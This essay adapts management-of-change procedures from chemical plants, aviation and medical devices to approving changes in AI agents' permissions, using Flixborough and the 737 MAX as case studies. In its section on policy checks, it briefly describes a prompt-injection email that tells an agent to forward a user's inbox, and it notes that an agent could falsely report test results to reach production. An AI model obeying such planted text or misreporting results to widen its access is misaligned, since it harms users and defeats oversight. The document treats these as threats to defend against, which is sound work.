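# Management-of-change procedures from process safety, aviation and medical devices as templates for approving changes to AI agents' constraints

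## What management of change is and what it would govern in an AI agent

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure for reviewing and authorizing changes to a hazardous system before anyone makes them. Chemical plants, airlines and medical-device makers all work under some version of it. It covers new equipment, new materials and changes to safeguards, which are any equipment, rules or procedures that prevent accidents or limit their harm. AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions, also work under limits, and the people who run them sometimes loosen those limits. Little has been published on whether MOC procedures could be used to approve or reject such changes, so most of the case for using them has to rest on analogy.

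### Flixborough

The chemical industry adopted MOC after an explosion at the Nypro works at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, England, on 1 June 1974. The plant made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one section, cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through six reactors in a row at 155°C under pressure.

On 27 March 1974, reactor 5 at the Flixborough plant began to leak. The next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long in its shell. The managers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect reactor 4 to reactor 6 with a temporary pipe, and restart. According to the official Court of Inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), nobody at the meeting saw the connection as more than routine plumbing, and only the area engineer was seriously worried about restarting before they knew why the reactor had cracked. The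 plant was ready to run again on 1 April.

The openings on the two reactors were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The reactors also stood at different heights, so the pipe needed a dog-leg bend, with flexible bellows at each end. The engineers checked that a 20-inch pipe would carry the flow and that a straight one would hold the pressure, but they did no calculation for the bent pipe. In that pipe, the pressure put a thrust of about 38 tonnes on the bellows and pushed them sideways, a load that bellows are not built to take. The engineers' only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and they consulted neither the British Standard nor the bellows maker's guide, which warned against this arrangement.

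The pipe held for two months, then failed during a start-up on a Saturday. The escaping vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaging 1,821 houses. Nypro's works engineer had left early in the year and the company had not yet replaced him. A senior engineer at a sister company was on call, but nobody had consulted him. He told the Court that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors first.

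The plant's safety valves were set to open at 11 bar. Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On* gives 10.3 to 10.4 bar as the pressure at which the bellows would probably fail. The managers never touched the valves, but from 1 April the valves no longer protected the plant. The British Standard called for a water-pressure test at 14.3 bar, well above the bellows' failure pressure, but the engineers only did a leak test with nitrogen at 9 bar. The pipe's weakness is not in dispute, but the cause of the pressure rise on the day still is. One later theory is that water boiled suddenly in the hot cyclohexane.

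The Court recommended that companies design, build and test any modification to the same standard as the original plant, though it thought such a combination of errors "very unlikely ever to be repeated". But companies began to control plant modifications after Flixborough, and soon process changes too, according to Kletz (2003) in *The Management of Organisational Change*. Kletz adds that they took several decades to see that staffing changes, such as leaving an engineer's post vacant, need the same scrutiny.

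A modern procedure would very probably have prevented the pipe failure, since any competent reviewer would have asked for the missing calculation. The crack in reactor 5 would have been harder to prevent. Someone had earlier sprayed cooling water on the reactor to dilute a small leak, and nitrate in the water corroded the steel. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an article in the same anniversary series as Turney's, doubts that a review would have caught this unless both a chemist and a corrosion specialist had taken part. Someone would also first have had to recognize that spraying water on the reactor was a change.

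### The American chemical rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, made MOC compulsory in 1992. In the notice accompanying the rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA explained that many of the incidents it had reviewed, including Flixborough, had followed some change to the process, though it did not say how many.

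The duty is in paragraph (l) of regulation 29 CFR 1910.119, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, and it is short. An employer must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to any facilities that affect the process. The one exemption is for a replacement in kind, a swap that meets the original design specification. Before any change, the employer has to settle five matters:

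1. The technical basis, which is the recorded reason why the change is needed and is expected to be safe. At Flixborough this would have consisted of two checks, one on flow and one on a straight pipe.
2. The impact on safety and health.
3. Changes to operating procedures. At least one Flixborough technician used to let the pressure climb a little above normal during start-up and then vent it. The Court judged this harmless on the plant as designed. Nobody asked whether it was still harmless with the new pipe in place.
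4. The time period necessary for the change.
5. The authorization requirements, that is, whose approval the change needs.

Before the process restarts, the employer must also inform and train everyone whose job the change affects. Several companies wanted to limit this duty to the people who operate the process. OSHA refused, reasoning that a maintenance or contract worker who had not heard of a change might cause an accident by working as before. The employer must also update the safety information and operating procedures to match the changed plant.

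The word "procedures" was added late to the list of things covered, after Air Products and Chemicals, a gas company, pointed out that the draft seemed to cover only physical changes and that new ways of operating deserved the same scrutiny. The addition matters for AI, where almost no changes are physical. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* also includes revised computer programs and altered alarms among the changes to review. It describes an arrangement that would suit an agent well, in which the operator acts freely within set limits of pressure, temperature and flow, and needs approval through the written procedure for anything outside them.

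Paragraph (l) contains very little about how to decide whether to approve a change. It sets no maximum acceptable risk and lets the employer choose who signs off. A company could address all five matters, document them well and still approve an unsafe pipe.

### Aviation and medical devices

In aviation the same duty is part of a safety management system, an organization-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. The American rule is Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, in the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), which regulators extended in 2024 to charter operators and aircraft manufacturers. An airline must analyse the risk when it brings in a new system, revises an old one or develops an operating procedure, and it must judge whether a proposed control will make the risk acceptable before it puts that control into effect. It must specify which levels of management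 may accept a risk, and identify one accountable executive with final authority over operations. Part 5 goes beyond OSHA's paragraph (l) in one respect, because the airline must also watch its surroundings for changes it did not make and repeat the analysis if they bring new hazards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, has for years required airlines and other service providers, but not governments, to manage change. Qatar objected to this gap in a working paper, ICAO's *Management of Change Established as a Standard for the SSP* (2019), where SSP means a government's "State safety programme". ICAO has since adopted an amendment that extends the duty to governments from 26 November 2026.

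A change to a medical device needs approval inside the company and may also need it from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, in force since 2 February 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485, under which a maker must review, verify and approve a design change before carrying it out, and validate it where appropriate. If the device reached the market through the FDA's ordinary clearance route, the maker must also apply again before selling a version whose changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. No new application is needed for changes listed in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorizes together with the device. Under the chemical rule, by contrast, OSHA inspects plants and can fine them but does not rule on each change in advance.

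### Where an agent's constraints are held

In a hypothetical case, a company uses a coding agent and bars it from writing to the production database, which holds live customer records. The agent writes migrations, scripts that change a database's structure or contents, and an engineer runs them by hand. A team asks the company to let the agent itself run migrations that have already passed on a test copy of the database.

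The ban is a constraint, a rule that limits what an AI agent may do. A company can keep such a rule in several places, and different people control each place.

| Where the rule is held | What the database ban looks like there | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | The agent's login can read production tables and cannot write to them | Whoever administers the database and its logins |
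| System instructions | A sentence in the standing text that the model receives with every task | Anyone who can edit that text, often the product team itself |
| Monitor threshold | A separate program scores each command for danger and blocks those above a set score | The security or operations staff who set the score |
| Trained refusals | The model tends to decline destructive commands | The model's developer, through further training |

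The first three belong to the harness, which consists of the instructions, tool connections and control code around the model. The fourth is in the model's trained weights, which the company using the agent usually cannot alter. The constraints there can still change, because a new version of the model can refuse more or less than the old one. The places also differ in how strongly they enforce a constraint. A read-only login blocks writes regardless of the model's output, whereas an instruction works only as far as the model follows it.

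Under a procedure modelled on paragraph (l), the team would have to write down why a pass on the test copy predicts a safe run on live data, what could still go wrong, which instructions and manuals need rewriting, how long the permission lasts and who must approve it. The company would also have to tell the engineers on night duty, because an engineer who finds a damaged table and believes the agent never writes to production will look for the cause in the wrong place.

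### Relaxation and tightening

Let A(s) be the set of actions the agent may take in situation s, where s includes every fact the rule depends on, such as whether a given migration has passed its test. A change from A to A′ is a relaxation when

A(s) ⊆ A′(s) for every s, and A(s) ≠ A′(s) for at least one s.

After a relaxation, the agent may do everything it was allowed to do before and something more. A tightening removes permitted actions and adds none. The database request is a relaxation because A′(s) contains one extra action, running a migration on production, where that migration has passed on the test copy, and A′(s) equals A(s) everywhere else.

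Many requests add some permissions and remove others. Suppose the team offers, in exchange for the new permission, to take away the agent's right to delete test databases. The new set A′ then lacks something that was in the old set A, so the change no longer meets the definition of a relaxation. But anyone can split such a change into two steps, first a tightening from A to the actions that A and A′ share, and then a relaxation from those shared actions to A′. The second step contains everything new that the agent could do, so giving something up elsewhere does not hide the new permission.

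When constraints sit in several layers, an action is open to the agent only if every layer allows it, so A(s) is the overlap of what the separate layers allow. Suppose an administrator gives the agent's login write access while the instructions still forbid writing. A(s) is formally unchanged, but the login's permissions no longer block writing, and the company now relies on the agent to follow its instructions. To catch this, a company would have to apply the definition to each layer separately as well as to the overlap.

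Some constraints are numbers. Say that the agent may take any action whose expected harm, the probability of damage multiplied by its cost, is no more than a cap d:

A(s) = {a : expected harm of a in s ≤ d}.

Raising d never removes an action, and it is a relaxation if any action's expected harm falls between the old cap and the new one. For example, a hypothetical migration with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $50,000 of damage has an expected harm of $50. Raising the cap from $20 to $100 would permit it, along with every other action between those figures, including those that nobody had in mind when asking for the change. If an analyst instead revises the chance of damage to 1 in 5,000, the expected harm falls to $10 and the migration is permitted under the old cap. This is also a relaxation by the definition, because the agent may now do more than before even though d has not changed.

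### Why anyone would loosen a constraint

A rule can stay in force after the reason for it has weakened. The hypothetical company may have banned writes when it had no test copy to try them on. Now that it has one, the ban prevents less harm than it used to, but engineers still spend just as many hours running scripts by hand, and they sometimes make mistakes doing so.

While drafting its 1992 regulation, OSHA proposed a strict rule that could create hazards of its own. The draft required employers to repair any equipment outside its acceptable limits "before further use". Companies objected that this would force them to shut down whole processes, and the oil company Amoco called shutdowns and start-ups "inherently dangerous operations". OSHA gave way, and the final text lets employers keep running and repair the equipment in a safe and timely manner, provided they take the steps needed to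 operate safely in the meantime. The companies had money at stake, but the danger they described was real, since Flixborough exploded during a start-up.

An approval process that is too slow also does harm. Mundy warns that an inefficient MOC process can delay safety improvements or lead people to bypass it. In the database case, an engineer can easily bypass it by pasting the agent's script into his own session, which has full rights, and running it without reading it closely. The agent's work then reaches production even though the ban is still in place.

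The managers at Flixborough also had a cost argument, since they could see how much each day of lost production was worth. The Court concluded that their wish to restart led them to overlook the hazard, though none of them knowingly risked anyone's safety. Similarly, the database team can count the hours that manual migrations take, but not the accidents that the ban has prevented.

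## Which changes must go to review

A review can only stop a bad change if somebody submits the change for review. The managers at Flixborough thought the bypass pipe was routine plumbing, so they might well have skipped a review even if the plant had had a procedure for one.

### Replacement in kind

The American chemical rule exempts only replacements in kind from review. Plants replace bolts, gaskets and valves constantly and could hardly operate if a committee had to approve each one. In principle the test for a replacement in kind is easy, since someone only has to compare the new part with the original design specification.

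In practice, the person holding the part often makes that comparison alone, if he thinks to make it at all. *Common Failures in Management of Change* (Clarke, 2019) draws on nearly 25 years of inspecting plants for insurers. Clarke has seen a site replace one valve with another without a review and, in an extreme case, a pump with a different type of pump. He insists that upgrading piping to resist corrosion also needs review, even though it is meant as an improvement. Settings can be even easier to change. Most sites keep a controlled list of alarm settings, but a panel operator can often alter the limits that protect equipment from slow damage "with only nominal referral". A distant purchasing office may approve a new crude oil without asking anyone whether it will corrode the refinery.

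For an AI agent, the closest match to a replacement in kind would be moving the same model, instructions and tools to a new server. A newer model sold under the same name would not qualify. A valve that meets the specified material, dimensions and pressure rating will do the same job as the one it replaces, but no comparable specification can establish what a language model will do.

### The coke drum at Anacortes

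Some changes involve no new part. *Management of Change*, an August 2001 bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes a fire at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The refinery had a delayed coker, which heats tar-like oil and runs it into drums several storeys high, where it becomes a coal-like solid called coke. The crew normally cooled a full drum with steam and then water, opened both ends and cut the coke out.

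On 24 November 1998 a storm cut the power while one drum was about 7 percent full. Power came back after two hours, and steam ten hours after that. By then, oil had begun to solidify in the feed pipe, and the operators could not get steam into the drum by the usual route. Steam normally opens passages in the tar for the cooling water to flow through.

The refinery had also faced a partly filled drum in 1996. That time the crew added water, and when they opened the drum, a torrent of water, oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended written procedures for partly filled drums, but the refinery never completed them.

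The supervisor in 1998 knew about that incident, so he told the night shift to add no water and let the drum stand. In the morning he met the operators, with no engineer present. The bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the drum's outer surface read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. They decided to inject some steam through a hose and then open the drum. They kept the number of people low and gave breathing apparatus to the workers unbolting the drum. When an operator lowered the bottom cover, hot vapour came out and caught fire, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contractors.

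Only the material next to the wall had cooled. The drum had stood for less than two days, and a heat-transfer calculation would have shown that it needed weeks to cool.

CSB does not explicitly say why nobody started an MOC review, but it notes that companies sometimes apply MOC only to physical alterations, and the steam hose was the only one here. The plan also contradicted no written procedure, because none existed for partly filled drums. The crew considered hazards and guarded against the ones they knew, but they had no one who could do the calculation. CSB recommends written limits for process conditions, so that a reading outside them triggers a review even if nobody is worried.

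The same bulletin covers an explosion that October at the CONDEA Vista detergent plant in Baltimore. A chemist and an engineer had planned to dissolve a reactor's sludge with water, which was itself risky, and went home once the temperature looked stable. Two supervisors then changed the specialists' plan by telephone, agreeing to add a short burst of steam. The night shift got a one-line instruction and applied steam continuously. The reactor exploded, injuring four people.

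The company in the database example could similarly attach limits to the agent's new permission, such as requiring a test copy no more than 24 hours old. Without a written limit, if the nightly refresh failed for three weeks, migrations would keep passing on stale data even though nobody had edited a permission or replaced a part. The limit would stop the agent's next run once the copy was too old, and somebody would have to decide what to do.

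### Screening by effect

Medical-device and nuclear regulators screen changes by their likely effects. Under 21 CFR 807.81, a change to a cleared device must go to review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. By the same test, the database request would go to review, because letting an agent write to live customer records clearly could have a significant effect. But the regulation's wording doesn't specify what reviewers should look for, and in a closer case two engineers can disagree in good faith about what counts as "significantly".

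The nuclear rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), is more specific. It allows a plant's operator to make a change without a licence amendment only if the change does not alter the licence's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. Four criteria cover more than minimal increases in the likelihood or consequences of accidents and malfunctions already evaluated in the plant's safety report. Two cover new kinds of accident or malfunction. Of the last two, one covers the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material, and one covers departures from the method of analysis behind the safety report. The operator must also record why a change needs no amendment.

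These criteria would be useful for the database request. A bad script damaging a table is a known accident, so the question is whether the change makes it more likely. Two agent sessions migrating the same table at once may be a new kind of accident, if only one engineer used to run the scripts. The criterion about methods would require review if a team kept the rule "passed on the test copy" but made the copy much smaller. All three criteria depend on a safety report that lists the accidents already considered, so a company without one would have to write it first.

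The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to loosen this screen. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a July proposal to let operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. It was apparently still pending in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reported that a different rule was the first major reactor change finalized under the executive order driving the reforms.

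### Comparing two permission policies

Where an agent's constraints are tool permissions, a program can do part of the screening. The method comes from cloud computing, where one badly written policy can expose a company's files to the whole internet. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a checking tool at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy grants. It then passes the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. To learn whether a new policy N grants anything that the old policy O refused, the solver searches for a request that satisfies

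N ∧ ¬O (granted by N and refused by O).

If there is no such request, N is no looser than O. The check covers every possible request, whereas a human tester can try only some. One of the paper's examples is a sensible-looking policy that gives everyone access to a course folder but stops students from reading the exam answers. The policy also lets any stranger read the answers. Zelkova settles 99 percent of policy questions in under 160 milliseconds.

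*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer policy language, designed so that a solver can always settle such questions exactly. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a free tool that compares two Cedar policies and reports the result as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. "More permissive" means the change is a relaxation, and "less permissive" means it is a tightening. "Incomparable" means that each policy allows something the other does not, so the change includes a relaxation and should go to review as one.

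AWS now uses Cedar for agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that checks each call and blocks any that no policy permits. In the article's example of an edit that is easy to misread, a shop's policy forbids bulk discounts on limited editions, and someone adds a condition that limits the ban to orders over 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though adding a condition looks stricter. The comparison of the old and new policies labels the edit "more permissive".

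*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) builds an approval gate on the same idea. A language model updates the agent's permissions during a task, and a solver classifies each update. Updates that narrow permissions take effect immediately, while those that expand them need approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack the agent, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and only 6 percent of updates needed approval. These results are encouraging, but the permissions last for a single task, and a company's changes to its standing rules could include a far larger share of expansions.

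To apply the check to the database example, suppose the agent may already run any migration on the test copy. Let d be the database a migration would run on, and let t be true if that migration has passed on the test copy.

- Old policy, O: the agent may run a migration on the test copy. (d = test)
- New policy, N: the agent may run a migration that has passed on the test copy. (t)

The new policy sounds like what the team asked for, but it allows more than they intended. The solver searches for requests that the new policy allows and the old one did not (N ∧ ¬O), which here means tested migrations on any database other than the test database (t ∧ d ≠ test). One solution is a tested migration on production, which the team intended. Another is a tested migration on the payroll database, which is allowed because the new policy no longer mentions databases.

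A solver may return only the solution that everyone expects. To find the others, the reviewers can write down the exception they are willing to approve, E, which is d = production ∧ t, and search for anything new that falls outside it:

N ∧ ¬O ∧ ¬E.

Payroll satisfies this, so the draft goes back. The reverse search, O ∧ ¬N, turns up a second mistake. With d = test and t false, the old policy grants the request and the new one refuses it. The agent could no longer run an untested migration on the test copy, so it could never get a new migration to pass. The verdict on this draft is "incomparable". A correct version is

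N′: d = test ∨ (d = production ∧ t),

which keeps everything in O and adds exactly E. It is still a relaxation and still needs approval, but the reviewers now know what they are approving.

The proof holds no matter who supplies the value of t. AWS distinguishes between facts in a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, and arguments that the model writes into its own tool call. If the agent reports its own test results, a false report gives it access to production, so the test system has to supply t directly.

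### Changes that leave the policy untouched

A solver checks only the written policies, but an agent can become more dangerous even if no one edits its permissions. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that Cedar's analysis needs an accurate description of a fixed set of tools and cannot check whether a policy matches what the organization wanted.

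The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let p(a|s) be the probability that the agent chooses action a in situation s, and h(a,s) the expected cost of that action. The expected harm in situation s is then

H(s) = Σ p(a|s) · h(a,s), summed over the permitted actions, A(s).

The comparison covers only A, but retraining changes p. In an invented example, some migrations pass on the test copy but then lock a live table, at a cost of $5,000 each time. If the old model writes one such migration in every 1,000 runs and the new model writes one in every 50, the expected harm from this fault rises from $5 to $100 a run. The solver would still report the two policies as equivalent, so the check would not prevent the increase.

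*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 techniques for adapting a trained model, including changes to its weights, its prompts and the material it retrieves. European Commission guidelines measure the size of a change by the computing it uses, with a threshold of one-third of the computing used in training. Afdideh and colleagues relay the objection that editing a model's stored knowledge, or steering its internal activity, can change its behaviour substantially with almost no computing. If so, a company that reviewed only changes above such a threshold could miss important ones.

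When a provider updates a hosted model, the customer may not know it has changed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses updates after which a system gives a new output for an old input and expert users cannot explain why. Many such updates fall short of the EU's "substantial modification" but can still change how much users should rely on the system. The paper opposes announcing every update, because users would stop taking in the notices, and proposes thresholds for disclosure instead. Thresholds make sense for notifying users, but for the approval gate, a company would do better to fix the model version where the provider allows it and treat each new version as a change, because it cannot set a sensible threshold for an update it has not examined.

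New documents are harder to control because people add them all day. Suppose an engineer writes a wiki page recommending that colleagues drop and rebuild any table that is locked. The agent retrieves the page and follows it, and the migration passes on the test copy, where nobody else is using the table. The engineer would not think of the page as a safety change, just as the people at Flixborough did not think of spraying water on a reactor as one. Some documents are also hostile. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an email contains a planted instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the attempt because the policy for that task has no rule allowing the agent to send email. If a standing rule had already allowed the agent to email anyone, Progent would have had no expansion of the agent's permissions to flag.

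A new tool can also fall under an old permission. One of the sample policies from Cutler and colleagues lets administrators perform any action in a to-do list application. If a developer later adds an action that exports every user's lists, administrators can use it at once, without any change to the policy text. Blocking by default does not help, because a rule already covers the new action. Companies can avoid this by naming the permitted actions one by one and by sending changes to the tool list through the same review as policy changes.

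### Whether tightenings need review

Shi and colleagues apply narrowings automatically because "narrowing is safe, since it only removes permissions". This is true against an attacker who wants the agent to make a harmful call, since a smaller set of permitted calls cannot contain a new harmful one. But narrowing can still cause accidents. If the company takes away the agent's right to undo a migration and one later fails halfway, the agent has to leave the table half-changed until an engineer is available. OSHA ran into the same problem with its draft repair rule, which would have forced companies into dangerous shutdowns.

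People can also tighten a policy by mistake. In AWS's example, a developer splits one photo-sharing policy into three to make it easier to read, and locks users out of their own private photos. The same mistake would be more serious if the files were backups.

Widening a permission can also stop an agent from doing something it could do before, if permissions run out with use. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe an agent that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. Its permissions form an ordered list, with one deletion of B first and one deletion of A second, and the system counts each call against the first permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, though it can delete A a second time. A comparison of single requests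 would miss this kind of fault. In a set of 51 revisions that they had written, their checker certified all 21 harmless ones and none of the 30 that broke a legitimate workflow. Cedar does not track earlier calls, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies as a limit for agents whose work depends on the order of actions.

Tighter limits also leave more work undone. Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials of a boundary that filters what an agent can reach. In their main comparison, the rate of data leaks and forbidden actions fell from 57.6 to 0.2 percent, but task completion also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. Work that was both safe and useful increased, so the boundary was a net improvement by their measure. But somebody still has to do the tasks the agent no longer finishes, and in the database example that may be an engineer in a hurry with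 full access rights.

Still, not every tightening should wait for a full review, which would delay the removal of dangerous permissions and overload the procedure. Clarke has seen companies build up massive backlogs by requiring a HAZOP, a detailed team study of hazards, for every change. Small changes then tended to escape scrutiny altogether. His advice on emergency changes suits most tightenings better. He recommends acting first under rules agreed beforehand, then returning to the normal approval process, usually within 24 hours.

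The exception should be any permission that the agent needs in order to stop safely, undo its work or call for help. The company can list those requests as a set R and have the solver search for

R ∧ O ∧ ¬N,

a recovery action that the old policy grants and the new one refuses. If the solver finds one, the tightening should wait for a reviewer. If the agent is doing damage in the meantime, the company can suspend it and put an engineer in charge of the recovery.

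## Reviewing the hazard that a safeguard was holding back

A reviewer considering a request to loosen a safeguard has to find out which accidents the safeguard prevents and what else would prevent them if it were gone.

A chemical plant should have most of this on file. OSHA's chemical rule requires employers to write down the safe limits for temperature, pressure and similar conditions, along with the consequences of going outside them. Employers must also study the hazards of each process as a whole, and the worksheets from these studies usually list the safeguards against each possible accident. A reviewer can look up every row that mentions a given valve or alarm, cross out that safeguard and see what other safeguards remain. If a row has none, the plant has no other protection against that accident.

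A company with an AI agent would have to build such a file itself. As in the plant's records, each entry could give the event that the constraint is meant to prevent, the conditions that made it necessary, and the other safeguards against the same event. If nobody wrote down the reason for a rule, the reviewer can ask whoever added it, look up incidents from about that time, and search the logs for actions that the rule blocked. Finding no blocked actions is only weak evidence that the rule is unnecessary, because an agent whose instructions forbid writing to a database may never try, and its read-only login then has nothing to block.

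### What-if review and HAZOP

The simplest method is a what-if review. People who know the process ask questions such as "what if the pump stops?" and write down the consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed. The review is quick and suits small changes, but it finds only the hazards that somebody thinks to ask about. The crew at Anacortes held something close to a what-if review before they opened the coke drum, but nobody asked how long the middle of the drum would take to cool.

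A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the British company ICI developed in the 1960s, relies less on inspiration. The team divides the process into short sections and states the intention of each, meaning what should flow through it and at what temperature, pressure and rate. The team then applies a fixed set of guide words to each part of the intention: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. Many teams add early and late. For example, applying "more" to pressure gives "more pressure", and the team looks for the causes and consequences of that deviation and the safeguards against it.

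At Flixborough, considering "more pressure" in the temporary pipe would have led the team to ask whether the safety valves would open before the bellows failed. The answer was probably no, but the team would have needed to calculate the strength of the bellows to find out. The guide words only make it likely that somebody asks for that calculation.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

HAZOP teams usually judge in words whether the safeguards are good enough. Layer-of-protection analysis makes that judgement numerical. The analyst takes one accident, estimates how many times a year its initiating event happens, and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed.

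Suppose a cooling pump stops once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Three layers stand between that and a burst vessel: an operator who responds to an alarm and fails 1 time in 10, a relief valve that fails 1 time in 100, and an automatic shutdown that fails 1 time in 10. The accident frequency is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year,

or once in 100,000 years. Without the automatic shutdown it is 0.0001 a year, ten times worse. Without the relief valve it would be a hundred times worse. The company compares the result with the highest frequency it will tolerate for an accident that serious.

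The operator in this example handles nine out of ten pump failures, so the plant might need its automatic shutdown once a century. Removing the shutdown would raise the risk tenfold, even if the team asking to remove it were right that it had never been needed.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the automatic shutdown both read the same temperature sensor, which is faulty 5 percent of the time. Each layer can still fail 1 time in 10 overall, if it has a 0.0526 chance of failing when the sensor works. But the chance that both fail together is

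0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053,

compared with the 0.01 that an analyst gets by multiplying 0.1 by 0.1. The true accident frequency is about five times the calculated one. Engineers who tested each layer separately would measure 0.1 both times and notice nothing wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A single sensor also played a central part in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

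MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that tilts the aircraft's nose up or down. Boeing added it so that the MAX would meet the handling rules in tight, high-speed turns. At first MCAS acted only when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds, let it act without high g-force, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

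After this relaxation, MCAS could move the stabilizer more than four times as far in one activation. Because it no longer required high g-force, a false angle reading alone could also activate it. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

#### The assessments that Boeing did not redo

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine the certification. According to their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing analysed failures for Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The experts found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had considered high-speed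 flight the critical case, so it saw no need to update the assessment when it added low speeds.

Boeing had analysed only the worst combination of failures in the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor fails completely while the other gives a false reading. It already rated this combination as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis after adding MCAS. It therefore missed the danger of a single false reading, which occurred on both flights. Managers at the Torrance refinery in California made the same mistake before an explosion in 2015, when they reused a written safety exception after conditions had changed.

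Boeing's main safeguard against a false activation of MCAS was the pilot. The company assumed pilots would recognize the problem in one second and respond within three more, figures that come from FAA guidance for test flights. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move just over 1 degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the assumed response times, and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event.

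The old limit of 0.6 degrees would have ended a single activation after little more than two seconds, even if the pilots did nothing. The new limit allowed it to continue for nine seconds. A reviewer who asked what the old limit was for would have seen that removing it made much more depend on how fast the pilots reacted. Boeing also decided that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would correct the stabilizer after each. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

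The same false reading also set off a stall warning and put wrong speeds and altitudes on the pilots' displays. In layer-of-protection analysis terms, the initiating event had weakened the layer that was supposed to stop it.

Boeing's arithmetic had a related problem. The company had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure had a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It met that limit partly by multiplying by 1 in 1,000, the chance that the aircraft would be flying in an unusual part of its operating range. The experts thought this figure was meant for choosing flight tests. After the redesign, MCAS could activate falsely without unusual flying conditions, so the factor should arguably have been close to 1, which would make the failure up to a thousand times more likely than Boeing calculated.

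#### What the approvers knew

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He later told investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). He was also unaware of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers repeated that finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but Boeing found no record of anyone sending them to the FAA.

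The FAA's knowledge of the redesign was also incomplete. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA many times about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. Boeing's account is compatible with the Joint Authorities Technical Review's findings that information about MCAS reached separate groups in fragments and that Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the low-speed function. Some people at the FAA had heard of the change, but they had no single document from which to judge it.

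In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the angle reading was wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either of the flights that later crashed. Participants in a meeting later that month concluded that other systems would react to the failure and that no redesign was necessary. The engineers' questions amounted to a what-if review, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that their colleagues had dismissed or inadequately resolved the concerns.

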